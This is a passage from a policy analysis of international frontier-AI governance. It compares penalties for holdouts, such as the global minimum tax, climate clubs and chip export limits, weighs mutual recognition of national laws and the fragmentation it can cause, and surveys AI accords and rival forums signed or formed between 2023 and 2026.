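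Flexibility probably made the penalty easier to accept. If the agreement had required a 15% headline rate, Ireland would have had to raise taxes on thousands of small companies, and Hungary would have had to raise its rate by two-thirds. Both could keep their headline rates, although the detailed rules for large groups were almost identical everywhere. Flexibility mattered much more for the United States, which refused the common rules and accepted an arrangement that recognised its own. However, the United States accepted after making a threat, and it took on no duty to change its law.

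Michel objects that the coordination was unnecessary. The largest increases in effective tax rates were among companies whose home country had an income inclusion rule, and any country could have taxed its own multinationals without an international agreement. This is true, but a country that did so alone would have put its companies at a disadvantage. The objection also doesn't explain why so many low-tax hosts changed their laws, which they had little reason to do until home countries began collecting the tax.

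### Climate clubs

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, separated the effect of the penalty from the effect of national freedom more clearly, though only in a simulation. Members of his club agree on a minimum carbon price, which each meets through its own policy, and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from countries outside the club. The tariff changes while members' freedom to choose their own policies stays constant, so the model shows what the penalty adds.

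He divided the world into 15 regions and tried tariffs from zero to 10%, with carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne. Without a tariff, only groups that cut emissions very little were stable. At $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent was enough to bring in all or nearly all regions. At $100, even a 10% tariff left the club well short of full membership.

In this model, letting countries choose their own policy attracts almost no countries to a demanding accord unless staying out also carries a penalty. The stricter the floor, the larger the penalty has to be.

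The model treats each region as a calculating economic actor and leaves out much of the politics. Nordhaus wanted governments to change trade law to allow the tariff and forbid retaliation, but such a clause probably could not have stopped the United States from retaliating. Its threat over the minimum tax was enough to win it an exemption from a penalty that more than 135 governments had endorsed.

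### Chips, trade and access to models

One proposed penalty for staying out of an AI accord is losing access to the most advanced chips. Belfield would reserve these chips for countries with certified regulation, and he argues that this could work because the supply chain is concentrated. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three companies, whereas each of the controlled goods in the nuclear trade has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The plan depends on frontier models continuing to need enormous amounts of computing power. Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms, or training spread over many smaller sites, would weaken the case for it.

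Trager and colleagues propose restricting trade with uncertified countries in any goods whose supply chains include AI, and possibly in chips. After a transition period, a country might have to write these restrictions into its own law to keep its certificate.

That condition addresses a weakness of the minimum tax, where far more countries protected themselves than helped with enforcement. Normally each member would rather leave the burden of punishing a holdout to the others. Under the certification plan, a member that refused to help punish holdouts would become one and face the same restrictions.

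In July 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a US-led international forum to set AI standards. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that the forum would also make AI technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". Being refused this reward could feel much like a sanction to a country without its own frontier developer. OpenAI sells the technology on offer, so it would have an interest in how widely the forum shared it.

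A government can interrupt access to models. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, and the company briefly withdrew both. But the United States acted alone and under its own law. Countries considering Altman's forum would have to trust it not to cut them off for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

| Penalty | What the holdout loses | What it costs those who apply it |
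|---|---|---|
| Top-up tax | Revenue it could have collected | They gain revenue, unless the holdout retaliates |
| Tariff on all imports | Export sales | Dearer imports and lost trade |
| Ban on chip exports | New computing capacity | Lost chip sales |
| Ban on importing its AI products | Foreign customers | Access to those products |
| No access to members' models | Use of the best models | Lost sales for the developers |

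Only the top-up tax raises revenue for the countries that enforce it. The other penalties cost more to apply, so an accord's members are likely to look for excuses not to use them.

### When the holdout makes the chips or the models

Most countries import both advanced chips and frontier models, so these penalties could put strong pressure on them to join, and many might do so quickly. Their membership would add much less to the share of frontier development the accord covers, because they do so little of it.

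The United States would be the hardest country to penalize for staying out. American companies design the leading AI chips but rely on factories in Taiwan, which rely on Dutch machines. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory cut off American companies that refused to follow an accord, but this seems very unlikely because both depend heavily on the United States for their security. Refusing to share models would not work either, since most of the models worth withholding are American.

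Under Altman's plan, the United States would lead the body that decides who has followed the rules. The United States would therefore control the reward, and it is also home to the developers whose compliance matters most. Other countries would have to obey the rules to gain access, but the rules might bind American companies only as far as the American government wanted.

A threat to withhold advanced chips has little force against China, which already cannot buy the best ones because of US restrictions in place since 2022. The incentive to join depends on how much better a country is treated inside the accord than outside it, so chips could still influence China if the United States offered to sell it more of them in return for membership. American officials who see China as a military rival would probably resist this. China also has its own chip industry and capable models, and the offer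 becomes less valuable as they improve.

Banning a holdout's AI products has more potential because even the largest developers want foreign customers. But a ban can easily hurt the members more than the holdout. Suppose country A stays out, and its developers earn 10 from sales in member countries, while the members' businesses gain 30 from using A's models. A ban would cost the members 30 and A only 10, so A would know the members were unlikely to keep it up for long.

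An accord could instead imitate the top-up. Say the floor requires safety tests that cost a developer 10 for each model, but A requires only half of them, at a cost of 5. Ten importing countries could let the developer sell its model on condition that it completed the missing tests in each of them and paid for the work. The developer would then pay

5 + 10 × 5 = 55.

If A adopted the full tests and the members accepted the results, it would pay 10. The developer would have a strong reason to ask its government to join, and the members would keep access to the model in the meantime. A would also keep control of the testing, much as a country with a domestic top-up tax keeps the revenue.

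This would be harder to run than a tax. If one country fails to collect a tax, another can collect the same money, but a test before release in Germany cannot undo a dangerous training run in California. Nor would the test cover a model that a company uses only in-house. The United States might also respond to the charges as it did to the top-up tax, by threatening the countries that imposed them until they agreed to accept American tests as they were.

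## Whether the design reduces or deepens fragmentation

The developer in the last example pays 55 instead of 10 because ten importing countries each repeat the same missing tests. This is a problem of *diverging rules*: governments want roughly the same thing but set different requirements or won't accept one another's findings. *Rival institutions* are a different problem, in which several bodies with different members claim to set standards for the same technology, and a government may have to choose between them. Either problem can exist without the other, as when two hostile institutions have nearly identical rules, so a common floor might reduce one kind of fragmentation and leave the other untouched.

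### One file for several laws

Companies can already avoid much duplicate work where national laws overlap. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, serves both as the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and as a public summary under the EU's Code of Practice. No accord required either government to accept a shared document.

OpenAI's framework covers risks that appear in either California's law or the EU's Code. Its figures for severe harm follow California's. It also lists harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, which is in the EU's Code but not in California's definition of catastrophic risk. Californians therefore learn a little about a risk their own law leaves out, but only a little, because OpenAI describes its approach to that risk as exploratory.

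Much of OpenAI's compliance remains separate. OpenAI OpCo, an American company, is responsible for compliance in California, while OpenAI Ireland is responsible for it in the EU and has its own board to oversee the risks. Some duties to update model reports apply only in the EU. In the framework, OpenAI promises to report incidents "within the required deadlines" but doesn't specify those deadlines. OpenAI also keeps its older Preparedness Framework, which may define catastrophic risk differently.

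An invented example shows how much recognition could add. Suppose the work that every law needs, such as testing the model, costs *b*, and the extra work for each country costs *e*. Under *n* laws, a developer pays n(b + e) if it prepares everything separately, b + ne if it shares the common work, and only b + e if every country accepts one country's file. With *b* = 10, *e* = 2 and *n* = 5, the totals are 60, 20 and 12. Sharing the common work saves 40 and needs no accord, while recognition saves only 8 more. But if each country insists on its own tests and *e* rises to 8, the totals are 90, 50 and 18, and recognition saves 32. Recognition is therefore worth most where countries would otherwise repeat expensive tests, and worth rather little for documents.

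Small companies have more to gain from common evaluation methods than OpenAI, which can afford several legal teams. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) argues that these methods would especially help developers in technologically underdeveloped countries by letting them show that they comply with several regimes without paying for certification again.

### How accepted differences harden

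A common floor lets each government join without replacing its own law. Over the following years, the regulator issues guidance, auditors train in the national procedure and companies build their reporting around it. If the members later decide they want a single text, replacing each law will probably be harder than it would have been at the start.

Differences in testing are the more serious problem. Suppose two countries both require developers to test whether a model can carry out certain cyberattacks, and both block any model that succeeds at more than 20% of the tasks. Country A gives the model one attempt at each task. Country B allows ten and counts the task as a success if any of them works. A model with a 10% chance on each independent attempt scores about 10% in A, but in B it scores about

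1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%.

The same model can pass in one state and fail in another under the same limit if the two states test it differently. An examiner could still approve both laws if the floor said only that members must test for cyber capabilities and set a limit. Drafters who want comparable results need to write into the floor, for all members, the number of attempts, the tools the model may use and how testers count a success. They can leave the rest of the procedure to each state.

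### Moving to the most lenient state

Recognition can also give developers a reason to move. Suppose a developer pays 30 a year to comply with its home country's law and would pay 12 in another member state, and moving costs the equivalent of 10 a year. If every member accepts a certificate from any other, the developer saves 30 − 12 − 10 = 8 a year by leaving. If each country instead applies its own rules to every model sold there, the developer must still meet the stricter law to keep selling in its home country, so it gains nothing by moving.

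Write *h* for the cost of complying at home, *r* for the cost in the most lenient recognised state and *m* for the yearly cost of moving. The developer has a reason to leave if

h − r > m.

A floor limits this gap because no recognised state can require less than the floor does. If meeting the floor costs at least 22, the developer can save at most 8 by moving, before counting the cost of the move, so it stays. Mutual recognition without a floor has no such limit. But the protection depends on the recognition test. If examiners approve a state that doesn't enforce its law, *r* can fall close to zero, whatever the accord requires on paper.

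A developer will therefore relocate only if one certificate opens the other members' markets, the difference in costs exceeds the cost of moving, and some state wants the business. Moving is easier if the applicable law depends on where a company has its legal seat, because the developer may need only lawyers and a new subsidiary. If the law depends on where the company trains its models, the developer has to find another large data centre, with the chips and electricity to run it.

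The familiar warning comes from shipping, where many owners register their ships in countries such as Panama and Liberia regardless of where they run the business, and port authorities respond by inspecting foreign ships themselves. Frontier AI developers depend more on particular staff and buildings than shipowners do, so countries may find it harder to attract them. There is little evidence either way, because the oldest of the frontier AI laws compared earlier has applied for just over a year.

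The EU keeps companies that provide general-purpose models from choosing their regulator by choosing where to set up, because the European Commission enforces the duties on those models for the whole Union. OpenAI, for example, provides its models there through an Irish company, but that doesn't let it choose Ireland's regulator. An ordinary accord has no such central enforcer. It could instead apply duties wherever a company trains or sells a model, as well as where it has its headquarters, and let a member suspend its recognition of another state's certificates if it had evidence of poor supervision.

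A more promising safeguard is for every member to accept the same test report but let its own regulator decide whether the model can go on sale. A developer would run the tests once, by an agreed method. This would stop the most lenient state from deciding for everyone, although a developer might face ten different decisions. The accord would also have to reserve this benefit for developers in member states. If it accepted a single report from developers in country A, the holdout in the last section's example, their cost would fall from 55 to 10 and A would lose its reason to join.

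### A baseline that many countries have adopted

Company reporting on climate and other sustainability risks offers a rare chance to measure how a global baseline affects fragmentation. In June 2023 the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), part of the IFRS Foundation, issued two standards for what companies disclose to investors, a general one (IFRS S1) and one on climate (IFRS S2). The standards bind companies only where a government adopts them, and governments may modify or add to them.

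Adoption has been quick. In June 2025, the IFRS Foundation (2025) counted 36 jurisdictions that were using the standards, had adopted them or were completing the steps to do so. Faber (2026), the board's chair, counted 42 in May 2026 and said they represented 60% of world GDP. The IFRS Foundation's July *Meeting summary* (2026) reports more than 45.

Those totals include countries that haven't finished adopting the standards. S&P Global (2026), a financial data company, counts those countries separately and found that 21 jurisdictions had adopted the standards by 1 January 2026. Its *August 2026* report shows that 35 had adopted them by 22 July and 11 more were planning to.

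In June 2025 the IFRS Foundation also described how closely 33 jurisdictions were following the text, with full profiles of the 17 that had finalized their approach and shorter "snapshots" of the 16 that had not.

| Approach to the ISSB standards | Final approach | Approach still open |
|---|---|---|
| Full adoption, or rules meant to match the standards or their results | 14 | 12 |
| Climate requirements only | 2 | 0 |
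| Part of the standards | 1 | 3 |
| Considering whether to permit their use | 0 | 1 |

Of the 33 jurisdictions, 26 (79%) were aiming for full alignment. That is a good result for a baseline that imposes no penalty for staying out, but the categories record what a government intends and are little guide to how strict its rules are. They are also more lenient than a recognition test. The IFRS Foundation prepares its profiles with the national authorities and checks the information, but a profile only describes deviations. No one rejects a country for adopting half of the text, so this baseline is looser than a common floor.

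Brazil was an early adopter and required listed companies to report under the standards from January 2026. S&P Global reports that Brazil's securities regulator withdrew the requirement in June, and that companies may now instead explain why they don't report. S&P Global's total includes voluntary adoption, so a change like Brazil's doesn't necessarily lower it.

National variants have not always become permanent, however. New Zealand had its own climate reporting standard before the ISSB issued IFRS S2. In June 2026, its standard-setter proposed replacing the national standard with a version of IFRS S2, largely because investors treat Australia and New Zealand as one market. The new version would keep some local changes and would not become mandatory until 2033. South Korea considered adding a third standard of its own but dropped it, citing the burden on companies among its reasons, according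 to S&P Global's May 2026 report. Japan split IFRS S1 into two standards, which changes the structure more than the substance. In New Zealand and South Korea, pressure from investors or concern for companies brought the rules closer together. It is less clear who would push for common rules on frontier AI, where regulators would be the main users of the reports.

### Whether companies still use several frameworks

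*Onset of Mandatory Sustainability Requirements Begins to Impact Global Reporting* (2026), from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), summarises a study of about 1,400 large companies in 22 jurisdictions. A third of those that disclosed sustainability information for 2024 referred to present or future use of the ISSB standards, up from 16% a year earlier. But IFAC notes that companies still use a mix of standards, and their use of three older standards and frameworks fell only by single digits over the same year.

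Companies appear to take up the baseline faster when the law requires it. Türkiye adopted the standards for the 2024 financial year, and 96% of the Turkish companies in the study then referred to them, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Standardization of sustainability reporting improves, but obstacles remain*. But companies that start using a new standard may keep using an old one. The figures predate most countries' requirements, so IFAC reasonably suspects that they understate the movement towards common standards.

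G&A (2026), a sustainability consultancy, found the same overlap in 2025 figures for the Russell 1000, an index of large American companies. Among companies aligning their reports with the ISSB standards, 79% also used SASB, an older set of industry standards, and 73% used GRI, which covers a company's effects on people and the environment. The SASB figure is a poor sign of fragmentation, because the ISSB has taken over those standards and draws on them. The GRI figure is better evidence, since GRI reports cover a different subject for a different audience.

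The ISSB and the EU also differ in purpose. EU rules require companies to report both how sustainability problems affect their finances and how they themselves affect the world, while the ISSB requires only information relevant to their finances. EIN Presswire's *International Sustainability Reporting* explains that the EU can treat foreign standards as equivalent only if they cover both, and says the EU is unlikely ever to fully accept standards derived from the ISSB's. The EU's draft rules would let foreign companies refer to information in their home reports, which would save some copying. But better cross-referencing can't settle a disagreement about what the reports are for. An AI accord could face the same problem if some governments wanted a floor only for catastrophic risks while others also wanted one for political content or fundamental rights.

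Adopting a baseline has not removed the burden on companies that work across borders. According to the IFRS Foundation's *Meeting summary* (2026), regulators noted in February 2026 that differing national requirements still cause trouble for companies with foreign subsidiaries or listings. As a remedy, they are considering "passporting", in which a country would let foreign companies and their local subsidiaries meet its reporting requirements by using the unmodified ISSB text.

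Under passporting, cross-border companies would follow a uniform text, while domestic companies would keep following the national version. This would not reward relocation, because cross-border companies would follow the same text wherever they were headquartered. An AI accord could use this approach for safety frameworks and incident reports, which are mostly documents. The approach would be riskier for decisions on whether to release a model, because a foreign developer might be able to avoid a stricter local rule.

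The ISSB's record can't show whether its flexibility brought countries in, since nobody offered them an equally strict text that they had to adopt whole. Faber says countries also join because their main trading partners have often adopted the standards already and because shared information makes foreign investment cheaper. He has an interest in promoting the standards, but both reasons are plausible, and they would also apply to a uniform text.

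### Rival forums

The United States and China have each built groups of countries around themselves, while the UN offers a forum to everyone. The UN has a scientific panel that assesses evidence on AI, and in September 2025 it launched a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, the dialogue meets every year from 2026, and its subjects include making national rules work together. The United States objected to the dialogue from the start.

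Premier Li Qiang proposed China's group, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in July 2025, along with a thirteen-point plan for AI governance that the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes. WAICO now has 29 member countries, according to Semafor's *Token diplomacy*, and President Xi Jinping has promised to use it to help align global rules and technical standards. Pax Silica, which the United States convened, deals mainly with supply chains for chips and AI. In November 2026, the United States and eight partners also agreed to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*, which cites a Financial Times report.

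The G7 has its own framework for "trusted partners" in AI. The Next Web (2026) points out that nobody consulted the Global South about it, and that China meanwhile conducts its AI diplomacy through the UN, the BRICS group of emerging economies and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation.

| Forum | United States | China | What it could add to a shared floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and dialogue | Objected to the dialogue | Supports a leading role for the UN | Scientific evidence and a meeting place for all countries |
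| G7 | Member | Outside | A joint position among rich democracies |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Member | Outside | Agreed test methods |
| Pax Silica | Leads it | Outside | Better access to chips as a reward |
| WAICO | Outside | Leads it | Technical standards for its members |

No forum in the table has the willing participation of both countries that host most frontier development. Even an excellent floor adopted by one of these forums would leave out a large part of the activity it was meant to cover.

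### Whether a shared floor could link them

When institutions compete, a common floor has an advantage over a uniform text because members may exceed a floor, so one national law can meet two of them. If a US-led group required incident reports within 10 days and WAICO required them within 15, a country with a 10-day deadline could belong to both. It could not follow two uniform texts that prescribed different procedures for the same report. Floors clash only when one requires something the other forbids, for example if one group required members to publish test results and the other treated them as state secrets.

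The forums could therefore keep their own members and staff but apply the same minimum standard. FATF and its regional counterparts already do this for money laundering by applying the same recommendations. For AI, the safety institutes could write the test methods, and WAICO and a US-led body could each examine their own members with the same questions. Teams drawn from both groups would need to recheck some of the results, since neither group would have much reason to trust the other's certificates.

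China and the United States may find it easier to agree on the content of a shared floor than to trust each other. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, sees the two governments' concerns converging, as both now treat AI safety as a strategic matter and worry about misuse of advanced systems. But it also sees their mistrust growing, and notes that some people in American policy circles read the founding of WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica.

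The UN can probably do only part of the linking. Chatham House thinks the UN's dialogue cannot bind the United States or China or compete with the groups they lead, but could promote technical compatibility and shared baselines among other countries. That would help companies and regulators there but add very little to coverage.

National implementation could even deepen the division. Each power could base a floor on its own law, approve its allies' laws and present the result as an international standard. The conditions for exemption from the global minimum tax already follow American law closely, and an AI bloc could likewise model all its rules on its leading member's law. A country that wanted American chips and Chinese models might then need certificates from two bodies. Either body could require the country to leave the other as a condition of approval, and flexible rules would not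 make that choice easier.

### One institution or many

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance Be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses the history of trade, environmental and security institutions to examine the wider choice between one central body and many separate ones. It gives two main arguments for a central body. The first is that a central body would have more political power. The WTO's rules, for example, have made negotiators of environmental treaties wary of using trade measures. The second is that a central body would be easier to take part in, because small governments struggle to send experts to many separate negotiations.

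They make three arguments against it. Large institutions can be slow. The first round of post-war tariff talks took months in 1947, while the Uruguay Round, with far more countries, took more than seven years. An institution that powerful interests have captured, or that suits an older technology, can also be very hard to reform. Finally, a body that tries to include everyone may have to weaken its rules, and they give the Paris Agreement as an example.

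*Forum shopping*, in which a government takes an issue to whichever institution suits it, can help or do harm. Rich countries moved intellectual property from a specialised UN agency into trade talks, where they had more leverage. But supporters of a landmine ban left a stalled negotiation and obtained the Ottawa Treaty. Cihon and his co-authors conclude that a well-designed central body could do better than a fragmented system, but locking in a bad one could be worse than fragmentation.

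The historical cases illustrate possible outcomes but can't show how often each occurs. The choice has narrowed since 2020 because governments have built several of the institutions that a central body would have to replace. Neither the United States nor China seems likely to close its own group and join the other's.

A common floor with national implementation sets the minimum centrally and leaves most of the rules to states. This avoids some delay, since a government can add an audit, as Illinois did, without waiting for an international vote. It also keeps a bad central rule from replacing every national one. But the floor still has to be weak enough for its least willing members to accept, and the recognition test is open to forum shopping, since a country that fails one bloc's test could apply to the other and be certified. To prevent this, the two blocs would have to accept a common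 examiner, or at least give each other's assessors access to their regulators' files.

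## Who has signed AI accords, and on what terms

Governments have signed six main international texts on AI since November 2023. None has an examiner who can reject a member's law, and only one is a treaty, so they are not a direct test of letting national laws count toward a common floor. But they differ in how much they leave to national law, and the governments that matter most for frontier AI have signed some but not others.

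| Accord | Date | Legal force | What states must do | Who sets the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | None | Nothing specific; they agree to study risks together and develop their own policies | Each state |
| Council of Europe convention | Adopted May 2024; open for signature since September 2024 | Binding on states that ratify, once in force | Protect human rights and democracy when AI is used, manage its risks, report to the other parties | The treaty in general terms, each state in detail |
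| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | None | Nothing specific; they share priorities such as wider access to AI | Each state, taking account of international frameworks |
| New Delhi declaration | February 2026 | None | Nothing specific; they support voluntary initiatives | Nobody |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | September 2026 | None | Coordinate standards, share incident reports, explore a new institution | Governments together, perhaps later a UN body |
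| Paris Declaration on AI safety and security | November 2026 | None | Build a common framework for evaluations, publish results, protect whistleblowers | National authorities, with common technical standards to follow |

| Accord | Signatories | United States | China | United Kingdom | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Council of Europe convention | 16, with no ratifications (July 2025) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
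| Paris summit statement | About 60 countries | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| New Delhi declaration | About 90 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Call for Control | 20 countries and the EU | No | No | No | Yes |
| Paris Declaration | 6 countries | No | No | Unclear | No |

The two texts with the most signatories require almost nothing of them. At the New Delhi summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. His government still signed the summit's declaration, presumably because the declaration did not subject AI to such governance.

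Provisions respecting national law are common in these texts, but they have not guaranteed American or British support. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments accepted that their approaches might differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", and all four powers in the table signed. The February 2025 statement, which Canada's Prime Minister's Office published as *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), similarly endorses open AI models "in compliance with countries frameworks" and the principle that countries should own their strategies. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports that 58 countries, including China, backed it, but the United States and Britain declined.

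### The convention's choice on private companies

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, began preparing its AI convention in 2019 and negotiating it in 2022. The EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, took part, but China did not.

The hardest dispute was over whether the treaty should cover private companies. The United States, supported by several other governments, wanted it to cover public bodies and let each state decide whether to include companies. The European Commission wanted it to cover public bodies and companies alike.

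The compromise in Article 3 requires every party to apply the treaty to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. Each party must also address the risks from other private companies in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". Each party declares its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it later.

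One party could apply the convention's duties to its AI developers while another declares that its consumer law and a voluntary code are appropriate measures, and both would be members in good standing. Each must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and regularly after that, and the other governments can question it. But the conference has no procedure for ruling that a consumer law and a code fall short. The convention therefore sets a very general floor, and each state implements it nationally and decides for itself whether its own measures meet it.

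Of all AI negotiations, these come closest to providing the evidence that supporters of national implementation need. A major power objected to a single rule for everybody, the drafters replaced it with a choice, and that power signed. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first signatories in September 2024, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025.

The compromise let governments choose their own method, but it also let them ask less of companies. The evidence is a single signature, which isn't enough to separate the two effects.

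Signing the convention obliged the United States to do very little. The Biden administration signed four months before it left office, and the United States has not ratified it. By July 2025 none of the 16 signatories had. Joining also required little new law from the EU, which planned to carry out the convention through the AI Act it had already adopted. The convention has so far shown that the United States and the EU will sign an agreement that gives them a choice on private companies, but not that either would accept obligations.

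### The Call for Control

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call for Control on 21 September 2026. By then, 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined, two of them from Finland, according to the Finnish president's announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026, in Finnish). Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. The list published by the Finnish president includes Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, but not France. Three days after the launch, the French news site ChannelNews also reported that France had not signed, in *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026).

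The leaders ask companies to adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation. They ask governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

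The word "mandatory" is weaker here than it looks, because the leaders address it to companies without promising a law to compel them. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the Call also sets no thresholds and creates no agency or testing regime.

It is also unclear whether national laws would count toward the "common standards". Governments could coordinate by writing a single text or agreeing on a minimum, and a new institution could do either. Signing the Call does not commit a government to either approach.

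Some of this vagueness was deliberate. Stubb told Politico that he personally favoured a UN body resembling the International Atomic Energy Agency. According to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), a Greek account of the interview, he left the institution's form open to avoid putting off governments with doubts about the UN. The organisers also decided not to ask for a slowdown or pause. Stubb hoped that the United States and China would eventually join, but neither did at the launch. The open-ended text may still have helped with other countries. The Straits Times reported that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, supported the Call and said that governments must keep looking for practical ways to involve more countries.

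Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement would take years, and that companies would carry on as before in the meantime. He thinks the EU and the United States could instead act now by enforcing existing European rules and laws against hacking, and by making developers liable. This is a good objection to waiting for a new institution, but a weaker one to a common floor, because counting existing laws toward the floor would give governments another reason to enforce them, provided that the examiners looked at enforcement.

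### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 people by video, including government leaders, researchers and the heads of AI companies. The resulting *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Government of the Netherlands, has the clearest wording on national implementation of the six. Its signatories promise to ensure strict compliance with "rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities", with oversight by those authorities and independent evaluation by third parties.

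A Canadian regulator could therefore write its own standard or recognise one that another country or an industry body has written, but nobody is responsible for judging whether the standard is rigorous. If one government required outside testing before release and another recognised a checklist that a developer had written for itself, both could claim to have kept the promise.

The wording fits the EU badly because the European Commission, rather than a national authority, enforces the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, and no EU official was on the list of participants. Those duties already apply in France, Finland and the Netherlands, so these countries' signatures probably add little to what their developers must do.

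Other parts of the declaration are more specific than the Call. Signatories agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. Developers promise to disclose known risks and to keep mechanisms for shutting down a model, even during training or internal use. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

The part on incidents is much weaker. The signatories only "recognize the value" of aligning how they classify incidents and of exploring whether a mechanism for cooperation would help. It sets no reporting deadline to compare with California's 15 days or New York's 72 hours. According to Libnanews (2026), the French presidency's announcement also gave no timetable or sanctions. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a technology law specialist at the University of Ottawa, told Global News (*Canada joins AI safety declaration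 but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*) that he had nothing against the declaration's content but expected it to fail without regulators to follow it up.

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the declaration alongside the six governments, but the United States did not. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google and Meta did not sign either. The company signatures extend the declaration to a large part of frontier development that the six governments do not reach. But the US government is best placed to set standards for OpenAI's training runs, and it has made no promise under the declaration to do so.

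#### Six signatories or nine

The Dutch page lists nine government signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Canadian government's list, which the Turkish outlet A Haber reported in *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), has only six governments, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also adds four civil-society organisations and a tenth company, Japan's Sakana AI.

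Six is the safer count of signatories. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's report *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, the leaders of eight countries joined Macron at the meeting. Those eight countries and France are the same nine listed on the Dutch page, which suggests that somebody copied a list of participants. The Dutch page appeared a day after the Canadian one, so Britain and Sierra Leone could have signed in between, but Japan did not. Its chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said on 10 November that the government was still considering its response and that nobody should prejudge a particular approach at this stage.

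Japan's refusal is awkward for supporters of national implementation. In a statement reproduced in ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026), Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that Japan shared the goal of making frontier AI safe, but that various approaches were possible, including on oversight. The declaration's wording on national authorities allows almost exactly that, yet Japan did not sign. It may have objected to something else in the text, such as independent third-party evaluation or the planned common framework. Or Japan may prefer to lead, since Takaichi plans to host her own AI summit and wants other governments to make better use of the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 framework that Japan launched in 2023.

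The meeting allows a rough comparison with the Call. Five of the nine governments present (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) had signed the Call seven weeks earlier, and all five signed the new text too. France, Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain had not signed the Call. According to the Canadian list, only the host signed the new text out of those four. If Britain and Sierra Leone also signed, the figure rises to three out of four, a much better result for the design. The comparison can support very little because it depends so heavily on those two uncertain signatures.

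### The American position

President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). His administration had taken a similar position since its first weeks in office. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry.

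The United States has also turned down a proposal much smaller than a global regulator. France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026, proposed a high-level group to test advanced models and share information about incidents. According to UA.News' *US rejects France’s G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026), which relays Politico Europe, the French digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, sought commitments at two ministerial meetings in September and October. The United States would not join a statement with the other six countries and asked them to wait for its own assessment. An unnamed White House official called the plan vague and worried about unnecessary bureaucracy. France instead published a summary in its own name and intends to try again in December.

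The proposed group, as reported, would not have written rules, so each G7 government could have kept its laws unchanged. The administration's reluctance therefore extends to shared testing and shared information, which any serious recognition test would need.

The United States cooperates with other countries on some AI issues. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that it joined a G7 statement in June 2026 in which leaders promised closer coordination on frontier AI and asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study its effects on financial stability, productivity and jobs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the November meeting in Paris, although his government did not sign.

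The Trump administration has also been willing to talk to China. Senior officials from both countries met on 20 September and pledged further talks on AI safety, The Straits Times reported. After Trump and President Xi Jinping met later that week, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. The administration seems to object more to international bodies with authority over it than to arrangements with other governments in general. It might accept a floor that two governments agreed on directly more readily than the same floor under the UN, though neither the United States nor China has proposed one.

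### China and the United Kingdom

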